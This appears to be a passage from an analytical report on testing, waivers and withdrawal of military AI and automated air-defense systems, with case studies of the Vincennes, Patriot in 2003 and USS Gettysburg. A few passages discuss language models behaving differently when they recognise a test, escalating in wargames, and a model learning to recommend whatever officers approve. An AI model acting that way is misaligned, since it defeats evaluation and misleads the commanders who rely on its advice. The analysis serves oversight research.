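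These results are good evidence that repeated trials can reveal a tendency that a single recommendation would not, but they are weaker evidence of misalignment. A model may escalate because the game rewards it, because it treats the game as fiction, or because its training texts contain more wars than quiet settlements. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. To learn whether Maven's current model tends to escalate, researchers would have to test it with the instructions and data that staffs actually give it, and compare its results with those of human teams.

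### Why peacetime test rates may not hold

Payne's deadline result suggests one way a peacetime test can mislead. A laboratory that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have underestimated how far it escalates when time is short, when a staff at war would most want its advice.

Battlefield data also vary more than test data. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven's recognition models, and that their accuracy can fall below 30% in desert where the weather changes the landscape. The first generation of models was sometimes less than 10% accurate in new terrain, according to Bot Mutiny. A test in one place is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in another, and a sound model in unfamiliar terrain could easily make more mistakes than a misaligned one in familiar terrain.

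The enemy also chooses some of the conditions a system faces. Suppose a classifier fails only on drones with one paint pattern, which make up 0.1% of the test set. Testers might reasonably accept that. But if Russia discovered the pattern, it could paint every drone that way, and the classifier would fail in every engagement.

Rare faults are difficult to rule out by testing. If a language model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.1%. A military command that sent it 20,000 requests a day could still see up to about 20 failures in that time.

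Language models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so a good result may not show how they behave in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

The field rate can also be lower than the test rate, because testers often write scenarios to provoke bad behavior, while most staff work consists of routine requests that provoke none. A commander can't tell from the test rate alone whether the field rate is higher or lower.

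### What logs, test ranges and second systems can settle

The best counterargument is that engineers can look for a cause using more than error counts. They can keep logs, repeat the engagement on a test range and compare the system with a second one. In peacetime, these methods together could probably tell apart most of the possible causes of the helicopter's wrong label.

A useful log would contain the raw sensor data, the software version, the label the system gave and what the crew did next. Engineers could replay the data with the interference filtered out. If the label became correct, jamming would be the likely cause. If it stayed wrong, they could change one detail at a time, such as the direction of approach or the number of other aircraft, and see what changed the label. They could run a language model a hundred times on the same request, since its answers vary between runs.

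Many of these records never reach investigators in wartime. An attack drone's computer is destroyed when the drone explodes, and jamming may stop it from sending the data first. Commanders may also refuse to use recorders, as they did with Patriot in 1991. The case of al-Rawi shows that records can be inadequate even when the weapon survives and the strike is over. The Pentagon has had an official "traceability" principle since 2020 that calls for auditable methods and data, but its own investigators did not establish whether AI had helped select the target of that strike.

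On a test range, engineers could fly friendly aircraft and target drones past the battery in quiet and crowded skies, with the jamming on and off. If a fault appeared in crowded skies with the jamming off, jamming could not be its cause. In wartime, though, the crews, radars and interceptors needed for such trials are also needed at the front. Engineers may not have a copy of the enemy's latest jammer, and the enemy may change it before they finish. Officials can also delay trials by blaming the users, as happened in the US Navy, which took about 21 months after entering the Second World War to find and fix the main faults in its torpedoes.

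A second system is the quickest check because it can run during the battle. If an acoustic sensor detects a helicopter where the radar classifier reports a drone, the crew knows at once that at least one system is wrong, though it may not know which one.

Two systems can also be wrong together. If each errs 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one engagement in 10,000. If half of each system's errors come from a shared map or set of training images, both will be wrong in at least one engagement in 200. A microphone and a radar are a better pair than two vision models trained on the same footage, because a radio jammer that disrupts the radar doesn't affect the microphone. But a heavy raid can overwhelm both sensors, and a state short of sensors will be tempted to move one of the pair to a city that has none.

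## How war loosens testing and review

Before a system reaches the front, engineers can look for faults without weakening anyone's defense and measure how often it normally errs. Peacetime rules require armies to do this testing. In a war, every week of testing is a week without the new system, so governments look for ways to shorten the testing.

### Peacetime rules on switching a system off

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Developers must test such weapons under realistic conditions, and lawyers must review them. Some also need a senior review, with approval from three top Pentagon officials before formal development and from three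 again before fielding. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, including that AI must be "governable".

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, on controls | "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" | When operators must use them |
| Directive 3000.09, on engagements | A weapon that cannot finish within the intended time and area must break off or ask an operator | What follows if this keeps happening |
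| The "governable" principle | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | How much unintended behavior is too much, and who decides |
| US legal review | A check that the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law | Anything to do with switching it off |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The 1977 treaty binds Ukraine and Russia but not the United States. Article 36 makes no exception for wartime and does not mention deactivation.

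A weapon can therefore comply with all these rules by having a working off switch, but none of the rules sets an error rate at which a commander must use it. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Leaving the level open is sensible in a general rule, since an error rate that is tolerable during a missile attack may be intolerable on a quiet border, but someone still has to choose the level for each weapon.

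In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3. No new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

### Exemptions and the waiver for urgent need

Most of the AI now in combat would not need the senior review. A drone with terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous if a person picks the target, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt. The Maven Smart System probably falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would close that gap. A weapon like Russia's V2U, which appears to choose targets with no operator, would need the review.

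When a weapon does need senior review, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request the waiver: the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive does not define urgent need or limit waivers to wartime, and it sets no expiration date for a waiver or deadline for a skipped review.

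The waiver is narrower than Human Rights Watch (2023) suggests in counting it among the directive's "significant loopholes", because it covers only the senior review. The requirements for realistic testing, a legal review and deactivation procedures are in other parts of the directive and still apply, but under a waiver senior officials do not check that the developers have met them.

It is hard to know how much the waiver has mattered. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. The Pentagon disclosed no more after the 2023 update, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

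### The American changes of 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026). He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, so he may have meant agreement among offices rather than a model's aims. Either way, the US adopted a wartime attitude to testing before the war with Iran, while it was still largely at peace.

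The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth said barriers such as testing were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The team removing these barriers can take a dispute to the deputy secretary, who also grants waivers under Directive 3000.09.

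The board could presumably waive even the testing that an urgent-need waiver leaves in place, because Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute. It cannot waive the law of war or the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons programs. No published account seems to show the board exempting an autonomous weapon from testing.

Congress could limit the board by turning policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July. The Senate's defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If the bill passed, the board could no longer waive those rules.

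The strategy also aims to give the forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. To be 95% confident that a model makes a particular serious error less than once in 10,000 requests, testers need about 30,000 trials without that error. If people have to judge the answers and can review 1,000 a day, testing takes all 30 days and leaves no time to fix any problems. Software can grade many of the answers faster, but someone still has to write trials that resemble a military campaign.

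Two less noticed provisions affect how easily a command could stop using a system. Program managers must buy AI in modules that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help, which should make a system easier to replace. But exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review, so a headquarters that wanted to rehearse a week of manual targeting might have to defend its budget first.

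The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, ordered an update and annual review of Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum more harshly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

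The memorandum gives some support to both readings. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but it also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and directs officials to draft standard testing methods within 120 days. The yearly review could tighten the directive as easily as loosen it.

The memorandum's definition of controllability is weaker than the older principle, though. It requires the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but doesn't mention disengagement or deactivation. Switching a system off would count as corrective action, but so would patching it and leaving it on.

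Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor funds the work. They are mostly right. The memorandum assigns the testing methods to named officials, including the director of the National Security Agency, but it does not require anyone to certify that a particular model is ready. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so waiving rules evidently did not remove every cause of delay.

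In late September Hegseth extended the same approach to counter-drone weapons, some of which use AI, and he updated his instructions in November. The November version requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The article mentions no matching record of the risk of approving a request. Legal reviews continue, but they reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. A spokesperson had said that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy", as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported in October.

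### Testing at the front in Ukraine

In Ukraine, approval and combat testing overlap. The Defense Ministry normally enters a drone in its catalog of approved equipment, a step called codification, before buying it in bulk. But units also receive equipment from donors and manufacturers, so soldiers may fly a drone in combat before the ministry has approved it. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's agency for defense startups, invited foreign companies to have their products tested at the front also. A company sends its product and trains Ukrainian soldiers online, and they try it and report back.

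Corrections can be quick. Zvook, for example, needs only about a week of recordings to cover a new engine. But Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, its targets or the enemy's countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside its original approval. An army that meets new jammers every few weeks could not wait for three senior officials to complete a review each time.

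Failures are probably reported less thoroughly than the speed suggests. Ukraine counts successful strikes from video. When an attack drone loses its target and explodes in a field, there may be no useful footage, and its maker learns of the failure only if a soldier bothers to report it. Makers such as The Fourth Law also choose which results to publish.

### Whether combat is the better test

The argument for fielding systems quickly is that people die while engineers test them. In the earlier example of 100 drones a night, a sound system allowed 24 fewer hits a night than the fallback. If the system turned out to be sound, a 90-day trial would have allowed 2,160 more hits without preventing any harm.

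Combat can also be a more accurate test than a formal trial, because the enemy uses jamming and decoys. A careful trial of the Avengers team's first models on roadside camera footage could have certified them just as the Russian columns withdrew and the models stopped being useful. Patriot's clock error also came to light only through wartime recordings.

But combat mainly exposes faults that are frequent and easy to see. If good guidance hits half its targets and bad guidance hits a fifth, 20 flights produce about ten hits with the good guidance and four with the bad, and a unit can tell the difference within days. The failed flights waste some drones. Helsing's HF-1 seems to have improved in this way.

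Suppose instead that an air-defense classifier labels a friendly aircraft as hostile once in 5,000 engagements. The error has only an 18% chance of occurring in the first 1,000 engagements, and the first sign of it could be the death of an aircrew. A test range could find the fault sooner by flying many friendly aircraft past the radar with the missiles disconnected. Decision-support systems are even harder to test in use, because a bad recommendation may look like a reasonable one.

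Kane and Chaudhry add that hurried testing can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has established how it fails. Their argument is persuasive for a headquarters, where an officer can ignore a chatbot, but less so for a battery under attack, whose crew may have nothing else to use.

Front-line testing therefore works much better for cheap attack drones than for air-defense classifiers or software that advises on escalation. The American strategy barely makes this distinction, since it applies the same 30-day target to the newest models "across all echelons".

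### No agreed point of withdrawal

Testing before fielding also gives a commander a baseline for judging later errors. Suppose trials show that a classifier mislabels 1% of tracks, and the commander agrees in advance to restrict it if it makes four errors in 100 tracks. A classifier that still works as tested has about a 2% chance of reaching that limit by bad luck, while one whose error rate has risen to 10% will almost certainly reach it.

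If the army fielded the same classifier without trials, four errors in 100 would be hard to interpret. That rate would be alarming if the normal error rate was 1%, but mildly encouraging if it was 5%. The commander could use the first hundred engagements as the baseline, but then any fault present from the first day would count as normal. In theory, enough doubt would justify standing the system down, but the commander would have no measurement to show whether that threshold had been reached.

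US rules do little to fill this gap. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding, but only to identify when a weapon needs more testing, not when to withdraw it. The January strategy covers retiring AI systems, but it bases decisions about what to fund and what to drop "principally" on how much people use a system and what it contributes to the mission. A model that had learned to recommend whatever officers tend to approve could score very well on use, and perhaps on contribution to the mission.

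Heavy jamming could push a reliable system past a fixed error limit in the middle of a raid, and an enemy who knew the limit could try to provoke enough errors to reach it. So exceeding the limit should probably trigger a restriction or a test rather than a shutdown, and the number should stay secret.

Setting an error limit does not require a long trial. Even an urgent fielding order could give a provisional limit, name an officer to count the errors, and state what the crew will do when the count reaches the limit. The first limit would be partly a guess, which engineers could revise as results came in. A commander could still overrule it during an attack, but would have to decide to do so instead of gradually getting used to the errors.

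## What militaries did after Patriot and Aegis hit the wrong aircraft

Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003 seem to have had no agreed error limit, so commanders had to decide what to do after each wrong shot. Nobody suspected either automated system of misalignment, but their owners had good reason to doubt weapons they also needed. They kept both in service, with restrictions that ranged from almost none to an order that nearly took Patriot out of the war.

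### USS Vincennes, 1988

In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The Stark never fired back. Its fire-control radar was on standby and nobody had activated its Phalanx gun, the last defense against missiles, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026). The Navy afterward gave captains in the Persian Gulf more freedom to fire first at an aircraft that seemed about to attack.

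On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and Iranian military jets. The Airbus climbed along a civil air route toward Dubai. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people aboard.

Aegis recorded its data, so the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the system's measurements with what the crew told the captain.

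| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before launch | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had set the IFF equipment to listen for replies from the area around the runway and left it there as the airliner flew away, so a military plane on the ground could have answered. The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it on a small display and compare it with earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts suggested that someone had looked up the airliner's old track number, which Aegis had reassigned to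 a distant Navy jet that was descending.

The captain, Will Rogers, fired less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw. It recommended research into how crews handle stress on such ships. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted engineers to redesign the displays so that captains could find vital data quickly.

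Critics thought the inquiry had been too kind to the captain. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, wrote in 1989 that he had not considered the aircraft a threat and that the Vincennes had been too aggressive. In 1992 *Newsweek* reported that the cruiser had been inside Iranian waters and accused the Navy of a cover-up. Crowe acknowledged the ship's position but denied the cover-up. The inquiry was also generous to the designers of Aegis in finding that it worked as designed. A trained crew had to work out from the display whether an aircraft was climbing, which made the display a poor one for a four-minute decision.

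The Navy disciplined nobody and kept Aegis in service. It started a research program on decisions under stress and worked on displays and training. Banning automatic fire would have made no difference, because the captain had authorized the launch himself. Standing Aegis down would have removed the ship's only correct source for the airliner's altitude.

### The Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

Before dawn on March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet with a crew of two as it returned from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the jet began its descent, the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The operators had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent an identification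 friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply, and fired.

Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply when challenged. Engineers had written the criteria to cover such missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending toward an airfield. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

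The battery could send the encrypted IFF challenge, Mode 4, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Loading the Mode 1 codes would therefore have saved the jet only if that mode still worked on the aircraft.

Its communications equipment had also not arrived, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

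US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board put more weight on training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by CAPSS (2026), an Indian research center, also criticized unrealistic exercises, saying "all it trains you to do is just react".

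The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to call the neighboring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

The Army had seen the danger in exercises. UPI (2003) describes one from 1988 in which the military jammed IFF and radio signals. When friendly jets strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them half the time. With IFF working again, the rate fell to 6%. A simulation presented in 1995 found that waiting 60 seconds before firing would cut the risk of friendly fire by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing after the 2003 shootdowns again described electronic identification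 as having "low reliability".

A 60-second wait is a good rule against aircraft but would often be impossible against ballistic missiles. In 2003 crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radar missile, which damaged the battery's radar but hurt no soldiers, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. The battery's crew had reportedly taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode, so nobody would have been at the controls to check what it was tracking.

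The Air Force said the pilot had not known that the radar was American. Other pilots were less apologetic, and one said that the Patriots now had one radar fewer to target them with, according to the military newsletter Trench Art. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, crews maneuvered hard and called frantically for someone to make the battery break off. Distrust of Patriot was therefore hindering the air campaign as well as endangering lives.

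Commanders had already acted on the Tornado case. A British officer publicly assured his crews that the Americans had revised Patriot's rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". Under one of the new measures, Hawley writes, batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each shot.

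On April 2 this measure helped cause the next shootdown. Two Navy F/A-18s were flying back from Karbala when a Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile. The battalion command center accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made all three crews more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Patriot missiles shot down the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

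According to Central Command's public summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the batteries should prepare. The officer either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The track was false, probably a product of electronic interference. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker searched for a target and found White's jet.

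The two accounts may describe the same order, with Central Command recording what the order did and Hawley what it was meant to do. If Hawley is right, the restriction created a new way to make a mistake, because an instruction that used to prepare a weapon now fired it, and the officer had at most ten days to get used to the change. A rushed restriction can be safer than none, but crews need to practice it, particularly when the automation stays on.

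### The orders that restricted Patriot

After White's death the Air Force, which controls when Patriot batteries may fire, took away their authority to fire even in self-defense.

| When | Order | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Between March 23 and April 2 | Revised rules, with launchers on standby | A second look before firing, but automatic fire once a launcher was ready |
| After April 2 | No shot without specific Air Force authorization | Little practical defense against fast ballistic missiles |
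| After April 2 | No fully automatic launcher mode | A person had to take part in each launch |
| After April 2 | Pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable | Better identification, with less secrecy |

Hawley describes the first two orders, and Trench Art describes the others, drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Neither gives exact dates. According to Burnham's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*, the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, discussed the F/A-18 on April 5 without mentioning any restriction, so the strictest order may have come a few days after the shootdown.

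The second order was formally a restriction, but it came close to a stand-down. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to wait for permission to fire, and Hawley writes that the order "took Patriot out of the fight, so to speak". The radars and crews stayed in the field, and the Air Force could have lifted the order in minutes, so Patriot was still available in a way that a dismantled system would not have been. But a commander did give up most of Patriot's protection during a war because of two wrong shots, which counts against any claim that a state at war cannot do so.

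Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley adds that, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping. Limits on Patriot similar to those imposed during the war were still in place in 2017.

### What the inquiries concluded

US Patriot batteries engaged targets 11 times during the invasion, nine times against ballistic missiles and twice against friendly jets. Army researchers therefore put the system's fratricide rate at 18% of engagements. Hawley calls this rate unacceptable, and it prompted the study of Patriot crews that he led.

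The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the same record and judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success". Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and the board counted eight as intercepted and the ninth as probably intercepted. The board contrasted these nine missiles with the coalition's 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot fire units, a combination that could have produced millions of observations of friendly aircraft. It argued that with so many observations, even a very rare failure could kill someone.

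The two verdicts are compatible because one is based on errors per sortie and the other on errors per engagement. Patriot shot down a friendly jet about once in 20,500 sorties, but friendly jets made up 18% of its targets because there were over 4,500 sorties for every missile it engaged. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements.

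The 18% is also an unreliable guide to the future. With only 11 engagements, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to about 50%. Patriot's perfect record against missiles is similarly limited, because it covers only the nine that Patriot engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot stopped none of the cruise missiles. Of the missiles Patriot did not engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch, but the Army command's history does not fully explain why batteries did not engage the remaining nine.

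The Defense Science Board found three main faults. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defense systems did not share their data well, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot was also largely automatic, and its crews were trained to trust it. That approach suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the board wanted operators to have more control.

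An Army board of inquiry went further and said Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. It also recommended reprimanding the officer who ordered the launchers readied, because he had not stopped the missiles in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair, and Central Command decided against disciplining anyone. The inquiry also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its public summary did not specify which, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

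### What the Army changed

The Army announced in December 2004 that Patriot would remain in service with improvements. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connect battalion command centers to higher headquarters, and software that better classifies objects and matches multiple reports of the same object. These changes addressed the isolation of the Tornado's battery and the false track that helped kill White. The Army also revised its training so that crews would trust the software less.

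The largest proposed change was to move the decision to fire from the battery to the battalion command post. Since Patriot entered service, two people in a van had run each battery's engagements. The Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center at the command post, where a larger team with more complete information would decide when to shoot. Hawley compares it to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser.

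Before a 2006 test of the new center and software, crews completed their training events without reaching the expected level of skill. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley complained that the request to release the software described the system as in good order and mostly left out these problems.

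Three years after the shootdowns, the Army had improved its equipment and accepted that Patriot could be wrong, but it had not shown that crews could catch the system's errors. That helps explain how restrictions the Air Force had imposed in days could outlast the war.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Navy also had a friendly-fire case on December 22, 2024, this time while its ships were under frequent attack. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Hours after the group first struck the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, the Houthis fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships.

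TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser mistook a Super Hornet for a cruise missile and fired at it. The jet had been refueling other aircraft and was about to land on the carrier. Its two aviators ejected before the missile hit. About a minute later, the Gettysburg fired at a second Super Hornet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's 152-page investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment led to the two firings.

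Several kinds of equipment had failed or were out of action.

- The ship's IFF had broken down repeatedly during the cruise. It showed old data and failed to match replies to tracks, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working at the time.
- Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.
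- A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The crew made things worse because sailors were confused about what the ship was shooting at and missed or ignored calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's attack. In a statement reported by Janes, the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody pressed the captain hard enough to reconsider.

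Investigators held the captain responsible, concluding that his decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They acknowledged, however, that earlier events, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation. The Navy replaced him a little over a month after the shootdown.

The Navy also discovered that the IFF software problem affected other ships. Since the incident, it has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and has started 15 training initiatives. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the same long run of combat, and the Navy kept using Aegis while repairing it. The public account mentions no ban on a firing mode and no transfer of firing authority like the one in 2003, though individual captains may have received such orders in secret.

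### Why the Army and the Navy responded differently

The Army and Navy divided the work between people and software differently. Before 2003, the Army treated automatic engagement as Patriot's normal mode and made two people in a van responsible for stopping it. In the Navy, a larger team supports a captain who is personally accountable for each shot. The difference is partly due to the threats each system faces. Patriot crews mainly expected ballistic missiles, while a cruiser has to deal with ships, aircraft and missiles at once.

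The Navy's arrangement is easier to restrict because a person already makes the decision, but it is not clearly safer. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, and the Gettysburg crew did not know its data was bad. Adding people helps only if they have independent information and are willing to contradict the captain. On April 2, 2003, three Patriot crews agreed on a wrong identification, which made it more convincing.

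Part of the difference may also come from who was in danger and who had the power to stop the firing. In 2003 Army batteries were shooting down other services' aircraft, and the Air Force, whose own pilots were in danger, had the power to stop them. The Gettysburg was the air defense commander for the group whose jet it hit. Transferring that role would have required another ship that could do the job, and the IFF fault was not confined to cruisers.

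The difference in discipline fits this pattern. The Navy replaced a captain and kept his ship's system running, while the Army punished nobody and lost control over its batteries' fire. If investigators mainly blame a commander, his superiors can replace him and feel less need to restrict the equipment. That would be a mistake where the next captain is left with the same faulty IFF, as on the Gettysburg.

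### Would commanders restrict a system under heavy attack?

No published account shows the US withdrawing Patriot or Aegis altogether after these shootdowns. But the strictest restriction came when Iraq was flying no aircraft and firing few missiles. Phil Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why Patriot batteries had been targeting any aircraft at all.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of enemy missiles matters. Suppose the Air Force's order prevented all friendly fire, saving the three aircrew who died in 2003, but let through half the missiles Patriot would have stopped. As a crude measure of harm, Iraq fired 88 Scuds in 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, or about 0.32 deaths per missile fired.

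| Missiles Patriot would stop in a month | Expected deaths from the restriction | Aircrew saved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 19 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 90 | 14.3 | 3 |

On these assumptions, the order would have saved lives even if Iraq had kept firing at its earlier rate, but above about 19 missiles a month it would have led to more deaths than it prevented. This break-even point is uncertain. It would be lower if the Scud figure included Israeli and Saudi deaths, or if Iraq had used the chemical warheads that commanders feared in 2003. It would be higher after accounting for the friendly fire that would probably have continued without the order, and for pilots flying less effectively because they feared Patriot. Under most reasonable adjustments, though, the order would still have caused a net loss of life if missile fire had increased tenfold.

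The 1991 war shows that a narrower restriction can stay in force during a larger missile attack. Patriot crews were under "weapons hold", an order not to fire except in self-defense or on specific instructions, and they hit no allied aircraft while Iraq was launching Scuds. UPI links this caution to poor results in the 1988 exercise. Forbidding fire at aircraft added little risk because coalition fighters could deal with the few Iraqi aircraft that flew, and the batteries could still engage ballistic missiles.

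The same rule would not have saved the jets in 2003. A Pentagon official told UPI that operators could set up Patriot so that "no aircraft can be a target" while leaving it automatic against missiles. But the software had labeled the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles, so a rule based on those labels would have let Patriot fire at both. An effective restriction has to rely on something the suspected fault does not affect, such as a second sensor or the aircraft's location.

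The Defense Science Board's proposal for safe return corridors meets that condition. If batteries may not fire into a marked lane without higher approval, a friendly jet in the lane has some protection even when its IFF fails and the software mislabels it. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) points out that commanders cannot keep friendly aircraft out of range, because missiles and aircraft have to share the battlefield. A corridor lets batteries keep defending the rest of the sky. An enemy who found the lane could send drones down it, though, so commanders would have to move it often and tell every pilot and battery each time.

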